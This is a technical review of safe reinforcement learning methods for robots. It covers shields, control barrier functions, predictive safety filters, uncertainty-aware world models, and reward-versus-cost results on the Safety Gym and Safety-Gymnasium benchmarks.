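Shields come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. They suit worlds with finitely many states. A computer marks every unsafe state, then marks any state in which every action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this second step until it finds no more. During training and afterwards, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. The guarantee holds only if the agent starts in an unmarked state and the model correctly captures every safety-relevant effect each action could have.

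If every action carries some risk, however small, this procedure marks every state. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state below a chosen bound p. They first calculate β(s), the lowest probability of eventual harm that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and elsewhere it satisfies

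β(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′)

where P is the probability of moving to state s′. The usual way to solve this approaches the answer from below, so stopping early would understate the risk. They use a method that gives an upper bound.

The agent's state then includes a risk allowance, which starts at p. With each action, the agent also chooses an allowance for every state it might reach. The average of these, weighted by probability, can't exceed its present allowance, and no state may get less than its β. Suppose the allowance is 5% and an action leads with equal probability to a ledge, where β is 12%, or to open floor, where β is 0. The action needs an allowance of 6%, so the agent can't always take it, but it can take it with probability 5/6 if the alternative has no risk. Sootla and colleagues also add a budget to the state, but theirs falls by whatever cost occurs, whereas here the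 agent decides in advance how to divide its risk among the states it might reach.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy based on the state and the allowance keeps to the bound, even an untrained one. With an exact β, the best policy under the shield is also the best policy that meets the bound. They tested the shield on small grid worlds, a data-streaming task and a version of Pacman, with 81 to more than 100,000 states and bounds from 0.1% to 5%. The shielded agent stayed within the bound throughout training and earned more reward than CPO and a Lagrangian method, which seemed to learn the constraint but didn't do every task well. On two tasks with a bridge over lava, the shield slowed learning considerably because the agent had to discover a longer route.

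This guarantee assumes that the engineer knows the probabilities relevant to safety. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate these probabilities while the agent explores and compute a shield from the estimates. They must also choose how often to recompute the shield and how much risk to allow to improve the estimates.

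### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h measures how much room the robot has left. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(present state)

where α is between 0 and 1. If α = 0.1, the robot can use up at most a tenth of its remaining room in one step.

For the robot and the wall, h can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. When the robot is 4 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, it has 2 metres to spare. Holding its speed for one step uses 0.2 metres of that, which is the most the filter allows. Accelerating would use about 0.4 metres, which is too much. With 1 metre to spare, the robot has to brake at about half strength, and with none it has to brake fully. The filter therefore slows the robot gradually, whereas the original safety layer would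 intervene at the last moment.

Finding the nearest allowed action still involves only one condition on the next step, so it takes little more computing than the original layer. Finding h is the hard part. The guarantee holds only if, from every state where h is zero or more, some action within the motors' range satisfies the condition, and if the engineer knows how actions change h. The formula above would fail if the robot's brakes were weaker than assumed. The robot must also stay safe between decisions. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) uses a barrier function to find the torque closest to the agent's choice that keeps a spacecraft from pointing into a forbidden zone. It also shrinks the safe set slightly to cover the time between steps.

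Reachability analysis can calculate the largest possible safe set, but the exact method becomes impractical beyond about six continuous quantities, according to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Robots in Safety-Gymnasium observe more than 40 such quantities.

### Filters that keep a backup plan

At each step, a predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of actions that respects every limit, whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one, and that ends in a small region where the robot can stay safe indefinitely. For a wheeled robot on a floor where nothing else moves, that region can be the states where it is stopped clear of the hazards. The robot carries out the first action and keeps the rest as a backup. This method avoids calculating the whole safe set.

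If the robot has a backup plan at the start, it always has one, because after the first action the rest of the plan still leads to the safe region, and adding one more action that keeps the robot there gives a complete plan for the next step. This holds only if the robot can stay safe in that region indefinitely and the predictions are exact or have known error bounds. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that the region can be small and simple, because planning enlarges the set of states from which the robot can reach it. The robot must, however, solve an optimisation problem at every step. A variant called model predictive shielding needs less computation. It simulates one fixed backup policy, such as full braking, and allows the proposed action if that policy would still work afterwards.

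Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, built such a filter on a statistical model that gives a range for each prediction. If the ranges are reliable, the robot has a safe action at every step with high probability. They tested it on two simple machines, a pendulum and a cart balancing a pole. *Safety Assessment in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes the need to write the constraints by hand. Its shield allows an action only if the agent can plan a way back to a state it already knows is safe. This assumes that any state the agent can return from is acceptable.

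Schäfer and colleagues do the planning before training, since optimising at every step can be too slow for fast machines. They use a mathematical model and predictive control to find every combination of state and action from which the machine can continue to stay within its limits. A filter then replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that this set allows in the current state. In July 2026 they reported that an agent explored safely and settled on a stable policy on a real laboratory device with one moving joint. The method may scale poorly to more joints. If an engineer stored the set as a grid with 100 values each for a joint's angle, speed and motor command, one joint would need a million entries and two joints a trillion.

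### Filters in a learned latent state

An agent with a world model can check actions in its latent state, without equations for the robot's motion. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) built a shield that does this on DreamerV3, which SafeDreamer also extends, in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*.

1. A task policy, which learns to earn reward, proposes an action.
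2. The world model imagines many futures that begin with that action and then follow the task policy.
3. The shield calculates the share of these futures with no predicted violation.
4. If the share is high enough, the robot takes the action. Otherwise a backup policy, which has learned only to reduce cost, takes over for that step.

Under Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem, the shield has to sample at least (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) futures to estimate the probability of staying safe to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ. For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is about 3,000 futures. The theorem also requires the KL divergence between the world model's predictions and the true dynamics to be at most ε²/(2n²) in every state, where n is the number of steps ahead. With the same error and n = 20, the limit is about 0.000003. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and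 suggest that it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety.

This check uses imagined futures that follow the task policy, so it tests whether carrying on would be safe, but not whether the backup policy could still keep the robot safe once the check fails. Goodall and Belardinelli say that safety in that case depends on the backup policy having finished learning.

The experiments compared the shield with a version of DreamerV3 that uses an augmented Lagrangian, on three Safety Gym tasks with camera images. The results are averages over five runs, with violations counted over all of training.

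| Task | Training steps | Shield: reward | Shield: violations | Lagrangian: reward | Lagrangian: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 1 million | 17.3 | 9,354 | 19.2 | 24,996 |
| Point, goal with more obstacles | 1.5 million | 10.6 | 29,720 | 15.8 | 52,157 |
| Car, goal | 1 million | 8.9 | 11,423 | 11.2 | 28,639 |

The shield cut violations by 43% to 63%, and reward was 10% to 33% lower, although the agents were still improving on the second task. Fewer violations are useful if mistakes during training have serious consequences. But there were still about nine violations per 1,000 steps on the easiest task, so the limit was far from holding at every step.

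*FAITH* (2026) replaces the search for a safe action with a second network that takes a proposed action and outputs a corrected one. This makes filtering fast on robots with many joints. The network is trained to change actions as little as possible, with a heavy and growing penalty on actions that a learned critic rates as unsafe. The filter is meant to impose a hard constraint, but because it is trained with a soft penalty, learning errors can let unsafe actions through.

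### Does filtering have to cost reward?

Oh and colleagues prove that an agent trained with a perfect safety filter can still learn the best policy that never breaks the limit. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action would take the robot out of the largest controlled-invariant set. It therefore blocks no safe policy, and any learning algorithm that would normally converge still does so with the filter in place. A policy that breaks the limit may still earn more reward.

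One experiment compared two approximate filters on the Car robot in Safety-Gymnasium, with fixed walls and pillars. Both used a learned fallback policy. One filter relied on a network's estimate of whether a state was safe, while the other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback and allowed the action only if the robot could then come to a safe stop. The simulating filter had no violations in any of five training runs on either task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of CPO and of an unfiltered agent whose episodes ended at the first violation. The filter that used the network's estimate allowed some violations, though fewer than either baseline. This supports simulating the fallback rather than relying on a learned safety estimate, at least when the simulation matches the world.

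The theorem does not cover overcautious filters, because they remove safe policies along with unsafe ones. If the engineer assumes the robot brakes at half its real strength, the robot's permitted speed at any distance from the wall falls by about 30%. Engineers often accept this slowdown deliberately, and some filters widen their margins when the model is uncertain.

### Agents that lean on the filter

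Filtering also changes what the agent learns. In the worked case, proposals of 0.7, 1 and 5 all become 0.6 and earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the mildest. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. An agent that is never penalized for unsafe proposals may keep making them, and would be dangerous if the filter failed or someone removed it.

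Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training an agent with a safety filter. The filter can be part of the environment, so that the agent only observes the results, or part of the policy, so that training calculates how each change to a proposed action affects the corrected action. Both arrangements lead to the same best behaviour in principle, but in practice aliasing does more harm when the filter is in the policy, because the calculated effect of moving an unsafe proposal towards or away from the limit is exactly zero. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, so a proposal of 5 is penalised more than one of 0.7. With remedies of this kind, putting the filter in the policy worked as well as or better than putting it in the environment across a range of tasks.

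An agent trained with a safety layer doesn't always come to depend on it. In Dalal and colleagues' recordings of their spaceship during training, the layer intervened less and less as the policy learned to steer away from the walls itself. Oh and colleagues instead treat the policy and its filter as one system, to be deployed together. That is reasonable as long as the filter is reliable, but it gives up the added protection of a policy that is safe on its own.

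A filter and a policy can also work against each other. When Goodall and Belardinelli first applied their shield to Safety Gym, rewards varied widely between episodes. They suspect the task policy kept steering along the shortest path through a hazard while the backup policy kept braking. Training became more stable when they also gave the task policy a soft penalty on predicted cost. After 10 million steps, though, the simplest penalty gave a reward of 16.6, while two versions that also reduced the influence of unsafe behaviour on learning reached 18.7 and 19.5.

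In the worst case, the robot stops permanently. If a hazard lies directly between the robot and the goal, the policy proposes driving forward, and the nearest safe action may be to stand still. The same thing then happens at every later step because nothing has changed. An agent trained with the filter in place can learn to go around the hazard, because it gets no reward for standing at the edge. A planner could get the same benefit by passing every imagined action through the filter before predicting the next state. It would then score a plan to drive through the hazard as a plan that stops at the edge. But a planner that looks six steps ahead will still choose to wait there if the way around takes twenty.

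## What happens to a limit when the learned model is wrong?

A planner applies a limit to the states its world model predicts, so a plan can satisfy a hard constraint in the model and still break the limit in the world. Younger tested such a planner on two Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, in results published in November 2026. The planner required every step of a ten-step plan to respect a margin around the hazards, but 21% of episodes still ended in a violation. The rate was about the same, 25%, for two planners that sampled 128 times as many plans in the same model and ranked unsafe plans last.

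For each planner, 93% to 98% of these violations followed a plan that had already failed the safety check in the model. The robot carried out the plan anyway because the planner had found nothing better and had no fallback. After a plan that passed the check, a violation followed within the length of the plan on only about 4 steps in 10,000. Model error may still have contributed to the violations, since an earlier prediction error could have led the robot to a place where no plan passed.

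### Why searching makes model errors worse

Engineers usually test a world model by its average error on recorded data. But a planner picks the plan with the best predicted result, and a plan can look good because the model underestimates its danger. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, notes that the search tends to find errors in regions the training data didn't cover. As with a learned cost function, even rare errors matter when a planner compares hundreds of plans.

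A low average error therefore gives little protection. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered the last layer of a model used to balance a pole on a cart. The controller then performed much worse, although the model fitted held-out data as well as before. The experiment shows that the usual accuracy test can miss such errors, but not how often they arise by accident, because the researchers searched for this change deliberately.

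*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies the problem theoretically. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. When the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, this is essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks every policy exactly as the real environment does or gives them all the same value. Restricting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't always prevent it either. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation can't occur. These results concern whether a wrongly ranked pair exists, and don't imply that a planner will choose the worse policy or that the difference between the two is large.

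Some failures come from the search rather than the model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) defines model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve with a given model and computing budget. The rest of a planner's failure rate is search error. In Younger's tests, one version of the planner started each search from its previous plan and failed in 58% of episodes, while a version that started from a sampled plan failed in 21% with the same models. Most of the first version's failures were therefore avoidable without a better model, though the sampled start needed extra computing.

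### Where the errors come from

Training data often contain few unsafe events. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose training data had no examples of it entering one of two forbidden regions. Given a plan to drive into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere, so a planner using the model would score the plan as safe.

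Engineers can deliberately stage accidents in a simulator to collect training data. For each group of tasks, *SafeDojo* used 1,500 simulated trajectories, half of them with collisions. It then adapted the model to real robots using 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so everything the model had learned about collisions came from simulation.

Errors also grow over the horizon, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose a model predicts that a robot moves 10 cm per step, but on a slippery floor it moves 15 cm. The error is 5 cm after one step and 50 cm after ten, which is enough to turn a predicted near miss into a collision. Video models such as SafeDojo's have a further difficulty, because they learn from clean recorded frames but then predict from their own imperfect ones. To prepare the model for this, SafeDojo occasionally freezes the input frames during training.

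Shorter plans accumulate less error, but they miss dangers further ahead. Younger found fewer violations with plans of 20 or 30 steps than with plans of 10. Each length used a separately trained model, so the improvement may not come from the length alone.

Hazards hidden from view cause errors even when the model has learned the physics perfectly. An obstacle may be behind something else, or it may have moved since the robot last saw it. Delayed observations have a similar effect. In a robot-arm experiment in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), the model received camera images that were ten steps old, or two thirds of a second at 15 steps per second, and had to predict from those.

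The latent state can also lose information that the sensors did pick up. A delivery robot may earn the same reward for carrying a full cup as an empty one, so training its model to predict reward doesn't teach the model to record whether the cup is full, even though a sharp turn would spill only a full one. Training the model to reconstruct its observations can help keep such details. When Huang and colleagues removed reconstruction from SafeDreamer's training, its cost stopped falling.

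A safety layer can introduce errors into the learned model if engineers later retrain the model on the robot's experience. Wang and colleagues point out that a model of the robot's physics must learn from the action the robot carried out, rather than the one the policy proposed. Suppose the policy proposes driving at a wall and the layer brakes instead. If the records pair the proposed action with the outcome, the model learns that driving at walls is harmless.

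### Wider margins

The simplest remedy is to keep the robot further from danger than the limit requires. On the easier of Younger's two tasks, widening the margin from zero to 0.5 metres cut the violation rate from 57% to 7%. But return, the total reward before an episode ended, fell from 1.9 at a margin of 0.1 metres to 0.6 at 0.5 metres.

On the more cluttered task, a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres cut violations from 37% to 13%, but a margin of 0.5 metres raised them to 43% and made the average return negative. The larger margin left so little permitted space that on 26% of steps the search found no nearby plan that met the constraint, and the robot had to carry out one that didn't. A stricter constraint can therefore make a robot less safe if the planner has no good fallback for when it can't find a plan that meets it.

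### Three predictions and one limit

A fixed margin doesn't account for the model being more reliable in some places than in others. Many methods therefore train several models, called an ensemble, on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty.

Suppose three models predict costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for a plan, and the limit is 0.5.

| Rule | Cost compared with the limit | Result |
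|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | Pass |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 0.76 | Fail |
| Maximum | 0.90 | Fail |

Taking the mean hides the third model's warning. The maximum is the safest of these rules, but one bad model can make it reject every plan. If each of five models independently gives a false alarm on 5% of safe plans, the maximum rejects about 23% of them.

Latyshev and colleagues object that the original constrained cross-entropy method ignores errors in its cost estimates. Their planner uses the highest cost that any ensemble member predicts for each step of a plan. It uses the ensemble's average for costs beyond the end of the plan, so its estimates are less cautious for distant dangers than for near ones.

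If the three models are equally credible, the probability that the cost exceeds 0.5 is one third. A chance constraint with a 5% risk limit rejects the plan, and one with a 40% limit accepts it. The designer can choose how much risk to accept, which the maximum doesn't allow.

But this probability measures how much the models disagree, which may not match how often accidents happen. If a hazard exists, a robot that follows a plan through it will hit it every time, however many models missed it. Wang and colleagues similarly note that a 5% risk budget is meaningful only if violations occur at about that rate in use.

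### Raising the predicted cost where data are scarce

Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add an allowance for model error to the predicted cost of each step:

padded cost = c(s, a) + κ u(s, a)

Here u measures how uncertain the model is about taking action a in state s, and κ weights that uncertainty. The word "penalty" is slightly misleading, because Ma and colleagues add the allowance to the cost rather than subtracting it from the reward. They then compare the total with the limit, so the constraint stays hard in form.

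For problems with a finite number of states and actions, they prove that a large enough allowance keeps every policy used during training within the true limit, with probability at least 1 − δ. The uncertainty in that result is

u(s, a) = √( |S| / (8n) × ln(4K|S||A| / δ) )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, K is the number of training episodes, and n counts how often the agent has tried action a in state s. Take 100 states, 4 actions, 100 episodes of 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05. If the agent has tried everything equally often, n is 250 and u is about 0.87. With κ = 1, even a policy that never touches a hazard would have a padded cost of 0.87 per step. Reducing u to 0.1 would take nearly 19,000 visits to each combination, or about 7.5 million steps in total.

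A guarantee this cautious would rule out most useful behaviour, so the practical method adjusts κ after each episode:

κ ← κ + α (measured cost − limit)

This is the usual update for a Lagrange multiplier, except that κ weights uncertainty instead of cost. Raising κ drives the agent back towards familiar situations. But κ can fall below the value required for the proof, and it rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit in the real environment. Raising κ also can't correct an error where u is close to zero.

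### Being hopeful about reward and cautious about cost

A pessimistic agent tends to stay pessimistic, because by avoiding everything unfamiliar it never collects the data that would show which unfamiliar things are safe. *SAFER* similarly criticizes methods that keep an agent where its model is reliable, because they give up any improvement that lies beyond the data. It instead stages failures offline, has an expert label them, and retrains the model on the states the planner actually reaches.

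LAMBDA, which As and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps a range of plausible world models and scores each policy by an optimistic estimate of its reward and a pessimistic estimate of its cost. Suppose three models predict rewards of 3, 4 and 8 for a policy, and costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. An agent that used the extremes would score the policy as a reward of 8 at a cost of 0.3. With a limit of 0.5, the policy would be within the limit, and its high estimated reward would favor trying it. If one model instead predicted a cost of 0.9, the agent would treat the policy as over the limit. LAMBDA enforces the limit with an augmented Lagrangian during training, so the pessimistic cost feeds into a penalty and doesn't filter plans.

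ActSafe extends the same idea to exploration. Wang and colleagues describe it as keeping a pessimistic set of safe policies while choosing informative exploration. The agent can then learn about uncertain places as long as visiting them is acceptable even under a cautious estimate. Both methods still need at least one of the plausible models to be close to the truth, because if every model underestimates a danger, so does the most pessimistic one.

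### Filters that avoid unfamiliar situations

Seo and colleagues' safety filter, UNISafe, treats a predicted state as a failure if the world model is too uncertain about how the robot would get there, even if the state looks safe. Its fallback policy, trained inside the world model, therefore learns to avoid both known dangers and states where predictions are unreliable.

The filter has to distinguish uncertainty from limited training data from ordinary randomness in the outcome. Each model in its ensemble predicts a bell curve for the next latent state. UNISafe measures how spread out the combined prediction is and subtracts the average spread of the individual curves. If all the models predict the same wide curve, the result is zero, and UNISafe treats the spread as randomness. If they predict narrow curves in different places, the result is large.

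The uncertainty check also has to use the action, not just the predicted state, because a model in unfamiliar territory often predicts something that looks ordinary, like the car that jumped to safety. In a test where the training data contained no failures, UNISafe detected 95% of unsafe states, compared with 56% for a method that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar. The result was sensitive to the uncertainty cutoff, which Seo and colleagues set from a separate batch of recordings. When they loosened it by 0.3, UNISafe detected only 43% of unsafe states.

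The next test of the filter used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each version ran from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known dangers only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe without separating ignorance from randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

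UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with a filter that covered only known dangers, but it intervened about five times as often. The cruder measure of uncertainty led to slightly fewer failures than UNISafe but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Models trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. Cao and Bansal showed this in September 2026 with a simulated car that travels 1.5 times as fast as usual in a slippery zone, which the training data didn't include. UNISafe's measure of disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and the car hit an obstacle. In the earlier example, this would be like all three models predicting a cost of 0.1 when the real cost was 0.9, so that even the highest prediction was within the limit.

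Their own filter measures how wrong the model has just been.

1. The world model predicts the next latent state.
2. The robot acts, and the encoder computes the latent state from the new observation. The distance between the two is the prediction error.
3. The filter sets a radius large enough to cover most recent errors, up to a fixed maximum. When errors grow, so does the radius.
4. Around the next predicted state, it searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value, a learned score of how well the robot can still avoid failure.
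5. If the lowest value is at or below a threshold, the fallback policy takes over.

Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.5, the threshold is 0.2, and the value falls by 0.1 for each unit of distance in the worst direction. With a radius of 1, the lowest value is 0.4, so the robot continues. With a radius of 4, the lowest value is 0.1, which is below the threshold, so the fallback takes over. In the slippery zone, the error rose immediately and the filter steered the car away in time.

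Cao and Bansal also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed recorded movements, including some that had originally missed, and counted how many misses each filter prevented. With delayed images, the best competing filter prevented half as many misses as theirs. When something jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe also did well, because its models' predictions did differ for such an unusual movement. But replays can't show whether a robot would go on to finish its task. In a separate simulated robot-arm task, UNISafe had the fewest failures after Cao and Bansal disturbed the model, but the arm often stalled. Their filter also left more attempts unfinished, because the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention.

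The proven guarantee on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius is weak. With the settings for the real arm, it allows the error to exceed the radius on up to 56% of steps in a ten-second run, and even this bound holds only with probability 75%. The guarantee covers only prediction errors, not accidents. The filter is also reactive, as Cao and Bansal acknowledge. An obstacle that no camera has seen produces no prediction error, so the filter cannot respond to it until it appears.

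### What closed-loop tests have established

In a closed-loop test, the robot acts on the model's predictions and then has to respond to the results. Wang and colleagues reviewed 163 works in October 2026 and separated evidence about predictions and plans from evidence about what agents did. They found good support for the individual links between predictions, plans and actions. Studies have shown that models are less accurate outside their training data, that their confidence estimates can be wrong, and that better-calibrated confidence can improve planning. Closed-loop studies, mostly in simulation, have found that methods such as SafeDreamer can reduce measured costs.

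There is much less evidence about how a prediction error leads to an accident. Few of the reviewed studies measured both how confident a model was about hazardous actions and how risky the chosen plans turned out to be. Measuring both matters because a model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about the plans a planner selects. There is also little evidence about recovery. In one experiment with a real quadcopter, researchers used prediction errors to detect unexpected forces, but they didn't show that the aircraft could then recover in time.

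### The same error under a penalty and under a constraint

The wheeled robot's two routes illustrate how model errors affect each kind of limit. The shortcut earns a reward of 0.9 but spends three steps in the hazard, while the detour earns 0.6 and avoids it. The planner with the soft penalty subtracts 0.2 for each predicted hazard step, and the planner with the hard constraint excludes any plan with a predicted hazard step.

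| Error in the model | Soft penalty picks | Hard constraint picks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Detour | Detour |
| Misses the hazard completely | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Predicts one hazard step on the shortcut instead of three | Shortcut | Detour |
| Predicts a reward of 1.5 for the shortcut | Shortcut | Detour |
| Predicts one hazard step on the detour | Detour | Neither |

Both planners fail if the model misses the hazard completely. The constraint has an advantage when the model overestimates reward, because reward doesn't affect which plans are eligible. This may be common, since Younger found that the model overestimated return for every planner tested. The penalty has an advantage when the model predicts a hazard that isn't there, because the penalized planner still compares the two routes sensibly, while the constrained planner has to use whatever fallback the designer gave it.

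These differences depend on the settings. A penalty of 0.5 per step would give the same result as the constraint in the third and fourth rows, and a constraint that allowed one hazard step would permit the shortcut in the third row. A strict constraint seems more robust to partial errors, but this advantage comes as much from its strictness as from its being a constraint rather than a penalty.

Direct evidence is limited. Liu and colleagues' comparison of a filter with penalty planners wasn't fully controlled. Younger changed the search but kept the model and the safety rule the same. Neither study varied the size of the model's error, so they don't show how quickly each kind of limit degrades as that error grows.

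Wang and colleagues recommend a test that could be adapted here. Researchers would score a fixed set of plans in the learned model and again in an independent simulator, then count how many the model wrongly marks as safe. They could compare a penalty with a constraint by adding errors of known size to the model and applying both methods to the same predictions.

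## What do Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium show about safety and task reward?

Most measurements of how much reward an agent gives up to stay safe come from two benchmarks, Safety Gym (2019) and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium (2023). In the first results, agents trained to respect a cost limit earned about a quarter to a third of the reward of agents that ignored cost. Newer agents do much better, which suggests that weak learning algorithms caused a good part of that loss. The rest of the loss depends on the task, and is small where a safe route earns nearly as much as a dangerous one and large where hazards are densely packed.

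### The tasks in Safety Gym

Safety Gym combines three robots, Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo, with three tasks. Point is the easiest to steer, with one motor for turning and one for driving. In the goal task the robot visits a series of positions, in the button task it presses whichever button is lit, and in the push task it moves a box to a target.

Other objects besides hazards also add to the cost. Vases are fragile blocks that the robot shouldn't touch or move, pillars are fixed obstacles, and "gremlins" are objects that move quickly. In the button task, pressing the wrong button also counts as a violation. The robot has a separate simulated lidar for each kind of object, so it never has to work out whether something nearby is a vase or a goal.

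Each pairing of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe, level 1 contains some unsafe objects, and level 2 contains many more. Levels 1 and 2 together make 18 constrained tasks, and their layouts change in every episode.

### Return, cost and cost rate

Ray and colleagues recommend three measures. The first two, average return and average cost per episode, describe the agent at a given point in training. The third, the cost rate, is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps, so it also counts the harm an agent does while it learns. With a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a run that stayed exactly at the limit would have a cost rate of 0.025, or 250,000 unsafe steps over 10 million steps of training.

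Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate has weaknesses. A run whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one, and a very long run can have a low rate despite a dangerous start.

To compare algorithms across tasks, they divide each algorithm's score by the score of PPO, which here ignores cost. The violation score counts only the cost above the limit. Suppose PPO has an average cost of 100, which is 75 over the limit of 25. An agent with a violation score of 0.593 would then be about 44 over, for a cost of 69, and an agent with a score of 0.026 would be about 2 over, for a cost of 27.

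### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times on every task, with a cost limit of 25. Training ran for 10 million steps with the Point and Car robots and 100 million with Doggo. PPO and TRPO were trained without regard to cost, while their Lagrangian versions took it into account.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate | Return, level 1 | Return, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
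| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 1.127 | 1.061 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.354 | 0.126 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.509 | 0.153 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.946 | 0.621 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost two thirds or more of the return. They lost much more on level 2, and more with robots that were harder to control. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 57% of PPO's return with Point, 37% with Car and 5% with Doggo. Doggo learned to walk and earned high returns without constraints, so the robot alone doesn't explain the low return. One likely reason is that a robot still learning to walk runs into hazards, and the rising penalty then discourages it from moving at all.

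CPO had a higher return, 0.784, but mostly failed to meet the limit. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that respects it. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), describes Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better than CPO, overturning a previous result in the field". That earlier result came from the 2017 experiments, where the tasks were probably easier and CPO usually had a danger predictor to help it.

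### What Safety-Gymnasium changed

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym, partly because the software connecting it to its physics simulator was no longer updated. The new version adjusted Point and Car to reduce shaking, and added a racing car and a four-legged "ant". It also added more realistic camera images, tasks in which several agents control parts of one body, and a pair of robot hands with limits on their finger joints.

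Two of the new task families matter most for the trade-off between safety and reward. In the velocity tasks, a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost for exceeding a speed limit. In the circle tasks, the robot earns reward for moving around a circle but must not cross boundaries that cut off parts of the circle.

Safety Gym's simulator has no built-in cost limit, so the designer chooses one. Ray and colleagues chose 25, and Ji and colleagues used the same limit, which has become the usual choice.

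Ji and colleagues also published SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, and CPO did better in their results than it had in 2019. It met the limit on all six single-agent velocity tasks. It met the limit on 8 of the 20 navigation tasks in their main comparison, while PPO-Lagrangian met it on 14. So Lagrangian methods still look more reliable for navigation, though by a smaller margin than before.

The ranking of algorithms can even depend on the code. Ji and colleagues compared their SafePO implementations with OpenAI's on the level 1 goal task with Point. In OpenAI's code, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 0.77 times the limit and CPO's was 1.99 times. In SafePO, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 1.50 times the limit and CPO's was 1.10 times, and CPO also earned more reward.

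### Where safety takes the most reward

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a set of results from another library by some of the same researchers, reports rewards and costs without dividing them by PPO's. This makes it easier to see how the trade-off between reward and cost changes between tasks. All agents trained for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25.

| Task | TRPO: reward | TRPO: cost | TRPO-Lagrangian: reward | TRPO-Lagrangian: cost | Reward kept |
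|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal, level 1 | 27.2 | 46 | 18.5 | 23 | 68% |
| Point, goal, level 2 | 25.6 | 202 | 4.6 | 26 | 18% |
| Car, goal, level 1 | 36.6 | 56 | 27.0 | 27 | 74% |
| Car, goal, level 2 | 32.2 | 191 | 3.7 | 40 | 11% |
| Point, button, level 1 | 30.6 | 134 | 6.9 | 31 | 23% |
| Car, button, level 1 | 22.0 | 343 | −0.4 | 38 | None |

Adding hazards barely changes the reward of an agent that ignores them. With the Point robot, TRPO earned almost as much reward on level 2 as on level 1 because it could still drive straight through the hazards. But its cost rose from 46 to 202, so meeting the cost limit would require removing seven eighths of its unsafe steps on level 2, compared with about half on level 1.

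The button task is difficult even on level 1. Gremlins keep moving, so a clear route may not stay clear, and every button except the lit one is also a hazard. With the Car robot, TRPO-Lagrangian lost all of its reward and still exceeded the cost limit.

The velocity tasks have a different kind of conflict, because the robot earns reward for speed and the constraint limits speed. Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98% and reward by 45% compared with PPO. The loss of reward follows from the task, and a higher speed limit would shrink it without any change to the algorithm. On the humanoid task, the eight constrained methods in their main comparison all kept between 64% and 73% of PPO's reward, which suggests that most of them were near the best reward the limit allows.

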